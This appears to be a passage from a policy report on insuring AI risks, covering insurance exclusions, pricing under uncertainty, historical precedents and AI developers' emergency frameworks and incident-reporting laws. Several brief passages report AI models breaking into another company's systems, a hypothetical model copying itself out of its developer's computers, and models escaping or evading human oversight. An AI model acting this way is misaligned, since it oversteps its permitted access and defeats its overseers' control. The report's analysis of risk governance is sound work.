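Since January 2026, Testudo has covered lawsuits against companies that use other firms' generative AI, including claims of defamation, copyright infringement and bodily injury. It advertises that it doesn't require invasive, time-consuming audits. That makes the policy easier to buy but gives Testudo less chance to find a problem before it causes a loss. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security. AI insurers may be tempted to do the same.

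These policies also have exclusions, and a small business could easily buy one that doesn't cover its use of AI. Testudo announced before its launch that it wouldn't yet insure AI developers, or companies that modify a developer's model to build their own product. AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, by contrast, describes an addition to its cyber policy for businesses that build their own generative AI model. According to CSIS, the addition doesn't cover companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

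The available cover is also poorly matched to the incidents that happen. Seven of the products that Leung and colleagues examined cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but a companion study they cite found no cases of it among 3,054 recorded AI incidents. Three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may cause losses that nobody reports, so cover for it could still be useful, but the mismatch suggests that insurers have started with what they can measure.

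Demand for AI cover seems strong, although survey answers may overstate how many firms would buy it. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, according to CSIS. The Geneva Association (2026) also found more interest among firms that use generative AI heavily or have already had a serious incident. This may indicate adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy.

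### What developers can buy for themselves

Frontier developers need far more cover than the specialist policies offer. According to CSIS, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. That is six times AIUC's limit, but only 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout treated as roughly the most a company could insure commercially. It would cover at most a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The $300 million figure is more than a year old, so OpenAI may have more cover now.

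Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of that settlement, and the company has reportedly considered using investors' money for future ones. Both companies have reportedly explored setting up captive insurers, which Microsoft, Meta and Google already use for some risks. A developer that puts $1 billion into a captive has that money ready for a lawsuit, but has no more money overall. A captive therefore helps more with moderate losses than with catastrophic ones, unless it also buys reinsurance.

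Developers also protect themselves through contracts like the one in the outage example. They make an exception for intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover many customers who are sued over copyright. The promise doesn't extend to deaths, discrimination or cyberattacks, so the customer may have to bear those losses. A stranger harmed by an AI agent hasn't signed such a contract, so they can sue the developer for the full amount, but they may find it hard to prove that the developer was at fault.

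### Prepared insurers, unprepared customers

Exclusions can look like good preparation, because insurers saw a risk they couldn't price and limited their losses before a catastrophe. Verisk confirmed on July 10, 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS presents the new exclusions as part of the market's reaction to such break-ins, but according to the dates it gives, the drafting came first.

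Insurers adopted these exclusions at least partly in response to existing lawsuits. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo. The exclusions therefore don't show that insurers expected anything worse than ordinary claims.

Excluding a loss doesn't prevent it, but it can encourage customers to take more care, provided they know about the exclusion. Suppose a company could spend $100,000 on checking its AI's output and avoid $300,000 in expected lawsuit costs. If its insurer covers those costs without ever raising its premium, the company saves $100,000 by not checking. If the company knows that its policy excludes AI, it can expect to save $200,000 by checking. If it doesn't know about the exclusion, it skips the checks and must pay any lawsuit costs itself.

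The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through definitions or application questions rather than a clause with AI in its title. Customers could easily miss such a change. Even a company that knows about an exclusion might be too small to pay the people it harms, so the exclusion can leave victims uncompensated.

Lam reasonably defends exclusions by arguing that insurers without them might refuse to cover a business at all. Insurers who exclude AI today may also later sell AI coverage as a separate product, as they did with cyber risk. For now, though, insurers are using exclusions to prepare only themselves. The exclusions protect the money that pays for fires and car crashes, but they don't provide any for AI harms.

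### The CSIS proposals

In a September 2026 CSIS paper, Gregory Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in the United States, and that they are regulating it by withdrawing coverage. He compares AI to Iranian oil. In 2012, sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying the oil, ports wouldn't admit uninsured ships, and exports fell. Allen fears that exclusions could similarly slow the use of AI, because many businesses can't risk uninsured activities.

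The comparison is limited because ports demanded proof of insurance, whereas most businesses can use a chatbot without showing anyone a policy. AI use has also kept growing. In surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of organisations reported using AI in 2026, up from 78% a year earlier. Frontier developers operate with much less insurance than they might need. Exclusions may have a larger effect once insurers apply them widely, especially if big customers start to demand proof of AI cover from their suppliers.

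Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop. Allen replies that his proposals would mostly help that market develop sooner.

He wants state insurance regulators to form a working group with federal agencies before the exclusions for AI agents spread. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be and identify what businesses can no longer insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI, excludes it or leaves the question open. Lloyd's similarly began requiring insurers in its market in 2019 to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. Some insurers would respond by adding exclusions, but their customers would at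 least know about them.

Another proposal is for governments to license independent organisations to test AI systems, so that insurers don't have to rely on what customers tell them. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five such organisations from July 2027. The idea came from Fathom, a nonprofit that also funded the CSIS research, as the paper discloses. Legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own testers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the testers would need a public licence and that their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they test. These rules would help, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed tester.

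Allen also proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. But he would start with a national database of AI incidents, because insurers need to know how often incidents happen and what they cost, and no single insurer has enough claims to work that out. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as American pilots report near misses, but the law would require them to report severe ones. Allen argues that these reports would give attackers little help. That is plausible for a report about a chatbot that invents a medical code, but less so for one about an AI agent that escapes through an unknown software flaw, so the database would have to keep some details secret.

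## How insurers estimate a risk with no record of losses

An insurer that covers AI has to set a price. For a familiar risk, it estimates how often customers will claim (the frequency) and what an average claim will cost (the severity), and multiplies the two. It then adds an extra charge, called a loading, for its expenses, the capital it must hold against a bad year, and the chance that its estimates are wrong.

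Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for up to $500,000 each against lawsuits over their chatbots. Each company has a 2% chance per year of a $500,000 claim, so the expected loss is $10,000 per policy. The insurer expects 20 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 31 in a year is less than 1%. Those 31 claims would cost $5.5 million more than the expected 20, so the insurer sets aside that much capital. Its investors want a 10% return on the capital, which adds $550 per policy. If expenses take up 30% of the premium, the insurer has to charge ($10,000 + $550) ÷ 0.7, or about $15,100.

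Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 2% is the chance that a flaw in the model leads to a claim against them all. The expected loss is still $10,000 per policy, but a bad year now costs $500 million. The insurer needs $490 million of capital, which adds $49,000 per policy. The premium rises to about $84,300, less than an eighth of which pays for expected losses.

The two premiums are 3% and 17% of the policy's limit, which is the most it can pay. Trout says insurance for professional mistakes by technology companies typically costs between 0.3% and 3% of the limit, and he calls anything above 10% exorbitant. Correlation alone can therefore raise a premium from the top of the normal range to a price few customers would accept.

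The example also assumes that the insurer knows the 2%. Insurers usually estimate a frequency by dividing the number of past events by the years of experience, which gives zero for anything that hasn't happened yet. A clean record can also mislead. Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, calculates that even if a reactor had a 1 in 300 chance of a serious accident each year, there would be a 19% chance of getting through 500 reactor-years without one. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

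Past claims also become less useful when the technology changes. Cyber insurers had years of data by 2019, but a wave of ransomware claims that year and the next surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). According to a Geneva Association assessment cited by CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether they can insure a risk, and strains five more. The most basic failure is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist.

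### The price of a vague probability

Several experiments have tested how insurers respond to uncertain probabilities. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues asked professional underwriters and actuaries to price hypothetical risks. Some descriptions gave a precise probability, while others gave a comparable figure but said experts were unsure of it. The professionals generally wanted a higher premium when the probability was uncertain, even though a simple calculation would give both risks the same expected loss.

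Laure Cabantous, Kunreuther and colleagues later distinguished cases where experts agreed on a range of probabilities from cases where each group of experts gave a precise figure but the groups disagreed. American insurers charged more in both cases than for a known probability. For floods and hurricanes they tended to charge most when the experts disagreed, but for house fires they charged more when the experts agreed on a range. Forecasters disagree enormously about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the results for floods and hurricanes suggest that insurers would charge much more to cover it than they would for a known probability.

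These quotes were hypothetical and covered familiar hazards, and the people giving them couldn't lose a customer to a cheaper rival, as they could in a real market. Trout expects ambiguity to push AI premiums up, but he also expects insurers to cut prices to win market share and collect data on losses. He thinks many would make only a modest effort to price the risk in advance, then wait to see what happened. A low premium for AI cover could therefore mean that insurers consider the risk small, or that they are charging less to gain a place in a new market.

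### What nuclear insurers knew

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for pricing the risk of a rare disaster. Trout writes that as early as the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be much closer than a government study's estimate of one every 20,000.

The figure of 1 in 400 comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, which they wrote for the US nuclear regulator. They didn't ask insurers for a probability. They worked backwards from premiums, using a formula that can be written as

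P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A)

- P is the yearly probability of an accident that uses up the whole policy.
- R is the premium.
- F is the share of all losses that comes from such accidents.
- N is the share of the premium that goes on expenses.
- S is the most the policy can pay.
- A adjusts for refunds, investment income and similar features.

For example, the owner of a reactor paid between $1 million and $1.75 million a year for $300 million of property insurance. Chernick and colleagues assumed that expenses took 30% and that the largest accidents caused 75% of losses. That leaves $525,000 to $919,000 a year to pay for a $300 million loss, which implies an annual probability between 1 in 571 and 1 in 327 before the adjustments. After making them and comparing the property and liability policies sold by commercial insurers, they settled on about 1 in 400, with a range of roughly 1 in 750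 to 1 in 200.

These premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. By then, American commercial reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 without the small early ones, and had suffered one accident of this kind. An insurer could have reached a figure near 1 in 400 by dividing accidents by reactor-years. The 1981 prices therefore can't show that insurers foresaw the risk.

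The two estimates also describe different events. Chernick and colleagues were interested in accidents bad enough to close a reactor permanently, while the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated how often a reactor core would melt, with a margin of a factor of five either way. Chernick and colleagues offered four possible reasons for the gap between the estimates: their own formula left something out, the government's estimate was biased, the events differed, or insurers relied on other information. The difference in events probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if every core melt had cost the liability insurers their full $160 million, the government's figure would have justified a premium of only about $12,700 a year, compared with the $380,000 the average owner paid.

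A price set before the accident makes a fairer test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, made a similar calculation for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. As Wood describes it, insurers charged $1,000 a year for each million dollars of liability cover between $40 million and $95 million, and about 58% of that, or $580, was available for claims. That $580 per million implied a probability of about 1 in 1,700 a year. The table compares the estimates.

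| Basis of the estimate | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1973 | Accident costing outsiders $40–95 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| Premiums in 1973 | Accident costing outsiders $25 million, as at Three Mile Island | 1 in 1,060 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Melted core | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Accident costing outsiders $25 million | 1 in 33,000 |
| Premiums in 1981 | Accident that closes a reactor for good | About 1 in 400 |
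| Operating record to early 1981 | Accident that closes a reactor for good | 1 in 416 to 1 in 517 |

For an accident the size of Three Mile Island, the probability implied by insurers' 1973 premiums was wrong by a factor of about two, and the government study's estimate by a factor of about 66. Wood is careful not to conclude too much from a single accident. If the government's estimate had been right, the chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years would have been only 1.5%, so the accident is strong evidence against that estimate. If the insurers' implied estimate had been right, the chance would have been about 38%, so the accident is consistent with their estimate, but also with many others.

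A premium can also reflect more than the insurer's estimate of the risk. According to Wood, the manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The figure of 1 in 1,700 may therefore reflect the lowest price at which insurers would do business, regardless of how large they thought the risk was. They may have believed that the risk was much lower and charged extra because they didn't trust their own estimate. This would still support relying on insurers, but more for their caution than for their ability to predict losses.

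Nuclear insurers were also pricing only part of the risk. When Congress limited the liability of reactor owners to $560 million in 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million and the government took on the rest. Trout acknowledges that policy limits protect nuclear insurers from a true catastrophe, and that their maximum cover has hardly grown since then after inflation. Within those limits, they seem to judge individual plants well. Their inspectors add surcharges for plants they consider less safe, and these surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports.

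### Terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout notes that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this. When insurers pulled back after losing $32.5 billion on September 11, the premium for each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Some of that increase reflected a shortage of capital rather than a new view of the danger, but insurers had still been giving away cover they later considered very expensive. They may be doing the same with silent AI cover.

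Life insurers came through the coronavirus pandemic fairly well. They had long used records of past epidemics to plan for a sudden rise in deaths, and European rules required them to hold capital for it. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled otherwise.

Cyber insurance is harder to judge. Trout uses the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks together cost insurers about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers' loss ratio was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years. He concludes that insurers had priced in such events.

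By his own standard, though, a ratio below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much. The ratio also covers only the losses insurers agreed to pay. He points out that cyber policies contain many exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, so insurers can make steady profits even if they have misjudged the worst losses. Estimates he collected for 2023 give an idea of the gap between insured and economic losses. One put insured losses from a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe in the United States at $30 billion. Another put the economic losses from a major attack at $1.1 trillion over five years.

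Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, because people working from home were easier to attack. He sees the losses as a failure to foresee pandemics rather than a failure to price cyber risk. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the ransomware wave to 2019 and 2020, so it began before the lockdowns. The pandemic probably made the attacks worse, but it can't be the whole explanation.

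Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a danger competently once they have recognised it, even if they are very unsure how likely it is, but fail badly when they haven't thought of it. The contrast between life insurers and business insurers in the same pandemic supports this conclusion. However, it is easy to decide after a loss that insurers hadn't recognised the danger. They knew before 2001 that terrorists existed and before 2020 that pandemics did, but they didn't foresee the size of the attack or the length of the lockdowns. Insurers have recognised AI too, but they may not have imagined the particular losses it might cause.

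### How "Dark Speculation" turns stories into estimates

If insurers do badly with dangers they haven't imagined, it might help for someone else to imagine them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to do this for AI. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Their procedure is meant to identify as many of the last group as possible before they happen.

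1. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a nonprofit, writes a detailed story about one AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters read the story and estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into one figure.
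5. The agency publishes the story and the estimates.
6. The agency writes a new story, and the process starts again.

Insurers multiply frequency by severity, as they do in ordinary insurance. With a record of real events, they calculate frequency by dividing the number of events by the years of observation, and severity by averaging the cost of those events. When the events are imagined, underwriters have to estimate both numbers themselves.

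Suppose there have been two AI incidents in four years, costing an average of $50 million each. The expected loss is 0.5 × $50 million, or $25 million a year. The agency then writes two scenarios. Underwriters think the first has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, which adds $50 million to the expected loss. They estimate a 0.1% annual chance and a $40 billion cost for the second, which adds $40 million. The combined estimate is $115 million a year, more than four times the estimate from the record alone.

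People who don't follow the procedure may still think of some of these disasters. If they do so 30% of the time, their average estimate will be $25 million + 0.3 × $90 million, or $52 million, which is $63 million short of the full $115 million. Carpenter and colleagues define the benefit of speculation partly by this shortfall. They expect it to shrink as other people become better at imagining disasters, so the early rounds should be the most useful. The agency should continue as long as another round is worth more than it costs.

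Much of the result still depends on judgment. If the underwriters gave the $40 billion disaster a 1% chance instead of 0.1%, the combined estimate would rise from $115 million to $475 million, and no record could show which was right. Somebody also has to choose the stories and decide whether two of them describe the same danger, so that the agency doesn't count it twice. Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is no "reality check" on losses from a disaster that hasn't happened. They allow for this by adding random errors to the underwriters' estimates, but assume the errors average out to zero. That won't be true if all the underwriters have read the same alarming or reassuring reports.

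Detailed scenarios also make it hard to estimate frequency. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme once asked insurers to consider a bomb containing radioactive caesium exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. These details help an insurer add up the damaged buildings and injured workers. But the chance of that exact event is practically zero, so a useful frequency has to cover all similar attacks, and someone must decide what counts as similar.

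Carpenter and colleagues want the people who estimate the risks to be different from those who write the stories, so that frightening stories don't produce exaggerated estimates. An underwriter who didn't write a story finds it easier to call it far-fetched. This safeguard fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. In the model, an exaggerated estimate could then lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology that was safe enough, especially in the early rounds, when few other estimates exist to balance it.

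The stories can be useful even when the numbers are poor, because a good one includes a step at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one example from the paper, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent. A government that read this story might make a contingency plan in which such a request to a model prompts security agencies to check laboratories' supplies.

The terrorism programme shows that part of the method is practical. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that the Treasury has made 11 of these annual data requests, that all but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The 2026 scenario combined a hijacked cargo plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million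 a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar one for AI.

In the scenarios, insurers estimate what a disaster would cost and who would pay, but not how likely it is. The programme therefore provides much stronger evidence that insurers can estimate severity on request than that they can estimate frequency, which is harder to estimate for AI risks. Cost estimates would still help a government decide how large a reserve to hold or identify which insurers might fail.

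### Whether insurance makes developers safer

An insurer can price a risk well enough to make a profit without making anyone more careful. Suppose an AI developer pays $160 million a year for $2 billion of cover. For $20 million it could install a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim from 4% to 2%, which would save its insurer an expected $40 million a year. If the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard works and leaves the premium unchanged, the developer would spend $20 million and the insurer would keep the savings.

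In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe a 2012 effort by the US Department of Homeland Security to help the cyber insurance market grow. The department brought experts together in the hope that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward customers who used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so well. More thorough checks cost money and annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer.

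Insurers also failed to learn much from their own claims. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods when defences improved. Insurers' efforts to limit lawsuits sometimes left no record of which safeguards had been in place. Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. But they think insurers could build reliable models for harms that are frequent and hard to hide, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

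Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers now agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. An insurer that can't work out the right discount for a safeguard can still refuse to cover anyone without it. In the example, the developer would install the $20 million safeguard to keep its cover. This answers part of the objection, but the insurer still has to know which safeguards work, and cyber insurers took about two decades to agree on a few basic ones.

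He also thinks that crude prices can do some good. If premiums rise with the number of people who use a model, a developer pays more when it releases the model more widely, even if the insurer knows nothing about its safety work. That would slow a race in which companies release products too quickly. It would not favour careful developers over careless ones, since both would pay the same for the same number of users.

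Trout puts most of his hope in catastrophic risks, for which developers' own incentives are weakest. He doesn't expect an ordinary insurance requirement to help. If a law made many companies buy around $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest developers would use captive insurers. He proposes a much narrower requirement:

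- It would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models.
- It would cover named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, and insurers couldn't exclude them.
- Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion of cover or more.
- Developers couldn't use captives, and their insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.

Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few would offer several hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that the market would fail well before $2 billion. He therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, under the threat that the government would otherwise make insurers create a joint pool, and the cover would cost more. Because the mutual or pool would have no other business, it would have reason to hire specialists, inspect developers and pay for safety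 research. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, as happens in the nuclear industry.

A mutual with so few members would spread the risk poorly. If five developers each paid 8% for $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect $800 million a year, and a single full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. Trout concedes that pooling isn't very effective for rare catastrophes. He expects the benefit to come from prevention, because an insurer that feared such a claim would work hard to prevent one.

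He again cites nuclear power as evidence, where serious safety incidents in the United States have fallen more than tenfold. Insurers inspected the plants during the decline, but so did the government's regulator and the industry's own safety institute, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the insurers caused. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector who learns what makes one safe can use that knowledge for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

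Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory liability insurance to licensed testers because an insurer risks its own capital on its assessment. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic that companies will be able to buy cover, because cyber insurance has become a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They could be right even if Schwarcz and Wolff are also right that cyber insurance did little for security.

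The two sides of the main dispute agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risk of an individual developer, and that they sometimes protect customers from lawsuits instead of preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude premiums may be enough to keep insurers solvent. None of them expects an unregulated insurance market to deal with catastrophic AI risk. But Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require audits and tests directly, while Trout wants a law that gives a specialised insurer the money and the motive to demand them.

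All three also want developers to disclose more about incidents and safeguards, so they welcome California's SB 53. The data would help regulators as much as insurers. In cybersecurity, the federal government waited for insurers to collect such data. Congress didn't pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, two decades after California passed the first American law on reporting data breaches.

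## What AI developers have planned for emergencies

A developer can usually stop a dangerous model faster than an insurer or regulator could act. Many large developers have published frameworks for handling the most serious risks from their models. Anthropic published the first, which it had worked on with METR, in September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts twelve companies with such a framework by December 2025. Twenty had promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and eight of them had not published one.

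These frameworks consist mainly of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who formulated the general idea, argued that people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is close. A manager who doubts that any model will ever help a terrorist can still promise to add safeguards if one does, because she expects never to have to act on the promise.

### From a test to a safeguard

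Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Evaluators test for this by asking the model about dangerous knowledge and giving it tasks with many steps. They also run uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt the same work, some with the model and others with only ordinary tools.

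Anthropic's experts then write a risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the model can go ahead. The tests are sometimes inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, so it switched on stronger protections as a precaution.

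Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The company also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy.

In the design that Anthropic described in 2024, preventive filters score an answer while the model is still writing it, and other software reviews conversations afterwards. The design also includes a preparedness routine for when somebody gets past the filters, in which engineers patch the gap or, until they can, tighten the model's instructions.

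The Opus 4 decision is good evidence that an if-then commitment can make a company act before anyone is hurt. It is weaker evidence that such a commitment can make a company take expensive measures, since Anthropic could add filters and still sell the model.

### Three frameworks, six questions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

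According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, which top management can reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Mengesha describes early-warning tests that lead to stricter safety requirements, and says all three developers name the bodies that decide. The table applies the six questions to each framework and the arrangements around it. "Not described" means that neither Mengesha nor *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes such an arrangement at Google DeepMind, though the company may have one.

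| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a plan? | Safeguards for each threshold | Safeguards for each threshold, and an incident response plan | Safeguards for each threshold |
| Is there a trigger? | Test results or, for AI research, a forecast | High or Critical capability; for incidents, an alert | Early-warning tests |
| Who has authority? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management, on advice | Named decision bodies |
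| Are there resources? | Security and monitoring projects | Response teams | Not described |
| Has anyone rehearsed? | Practice attacks on its filters, but no emergency drill in the policy | Yearly review of its legal framework, which isn't a drill | Not described |
| Does anyone outside check? | METR staff, and review of some reports | Four outside organisations | Not described |

All three developers have a plan and a trigger for adding safeguards. Who has the authority to act is less reassuring, because at Anthropic and OpenAI the executives who can hold a model back are also responsible for the company's sales. At Anthropic, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve the decision. But the founders and employees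 together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz.

### After harm has begun

Most of these commitments are meant to prevent harm. Mengesha mainly criticizes the frameworks for assuming that prevention will work. He describes a case in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. None of the frameworks he examined had an explicit trigger and response for that case.

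**Halting a model.** Anthropic's policy covers decisions to delay or pause development and deployment, but it doesn't name a person who can switch off a model at night or set a time limit for doing so. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitoring, an employee or a user can flag an incident, and response teams then assess its cause and scale and contain it. Developers can withdraw a feature quickly, as Google did in February 2024 when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Switching off a whole model would be harder if hospitals and banks relied on it.

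Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, so developers have to secure the weights before a theft occurs. Anthropic's 2024 plans included temporary access to the weights, approval by more than one person, and decoy copies that reveal an intruder. The access rules make theft less likely, and the decoys help the company respond sooner.

**Warning the authorities.** Google DeepMind promises to share information with appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level. That could give a government time to prepare, but an incident alone would not trigger the promise. Anthropic previously promised to notify the US government about models that needed more than its basic level of security. Version 3.4 of its policy omits this promise, although Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

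Anthropic's policy has no plan for helping people harmed by a model. They would have to rely on the courts and on whatever money and insurance the company had left.

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it will do when a model passes a threshold, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

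The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance another way. The code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to delay it.

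A developer must tell the Californian authorities within 24 hours of discovering a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death. Under the code, it has two days to report that its model has severely damaged part of a European power grid. These deadlines are short enough to help emergency services, provided that the developer notices the incident and recognises what it is.

SB 53 and the code both leave most of the response to the developer, which chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and decides who may switch off a model. Neither sets up a fund for victims. The maximum penalty for a breach of SB 53 is $1 million, less than 0.001% of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand in October. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

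Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents that these laws cover. OpenAI did this in May 2026 by publishing a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models it has released and some internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as including internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also separates its scaling policy from its legal compliance documents. California can hold a company to the framework it publishes under SB 53, but would probably find it harder to enforce a stricter promise made elsewhere.

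### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research applies if the company observes or expects a dramatic acceleration, because a developer that waits for a test result may find out too late.

The company could meet this threshold with a model that replaces all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It could also meet it through the pace of progress, which requires three things:

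- AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double the normal rate. The normal rate means both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computers.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

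Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, their combined effect is a ninefold gain. A developer that doubled the rate would therefore achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

Suppose a company's pace of research doubles on January 1, the first resulting models appear in July, and evaluators confirm the new trend in September. By then the company has made 16 months of normal progress in eight. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

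Eight days later the company announced, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold. The day before the announcement, in a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company wrote that it didn't think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the report was about a single model, while the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

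A forecast gives a developer more time but is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish because of Anthropic's redactions. Forecasts can also be wrong in either direction, and a company that may act early because it expects a danger could also delay because it expects the danger to pass.

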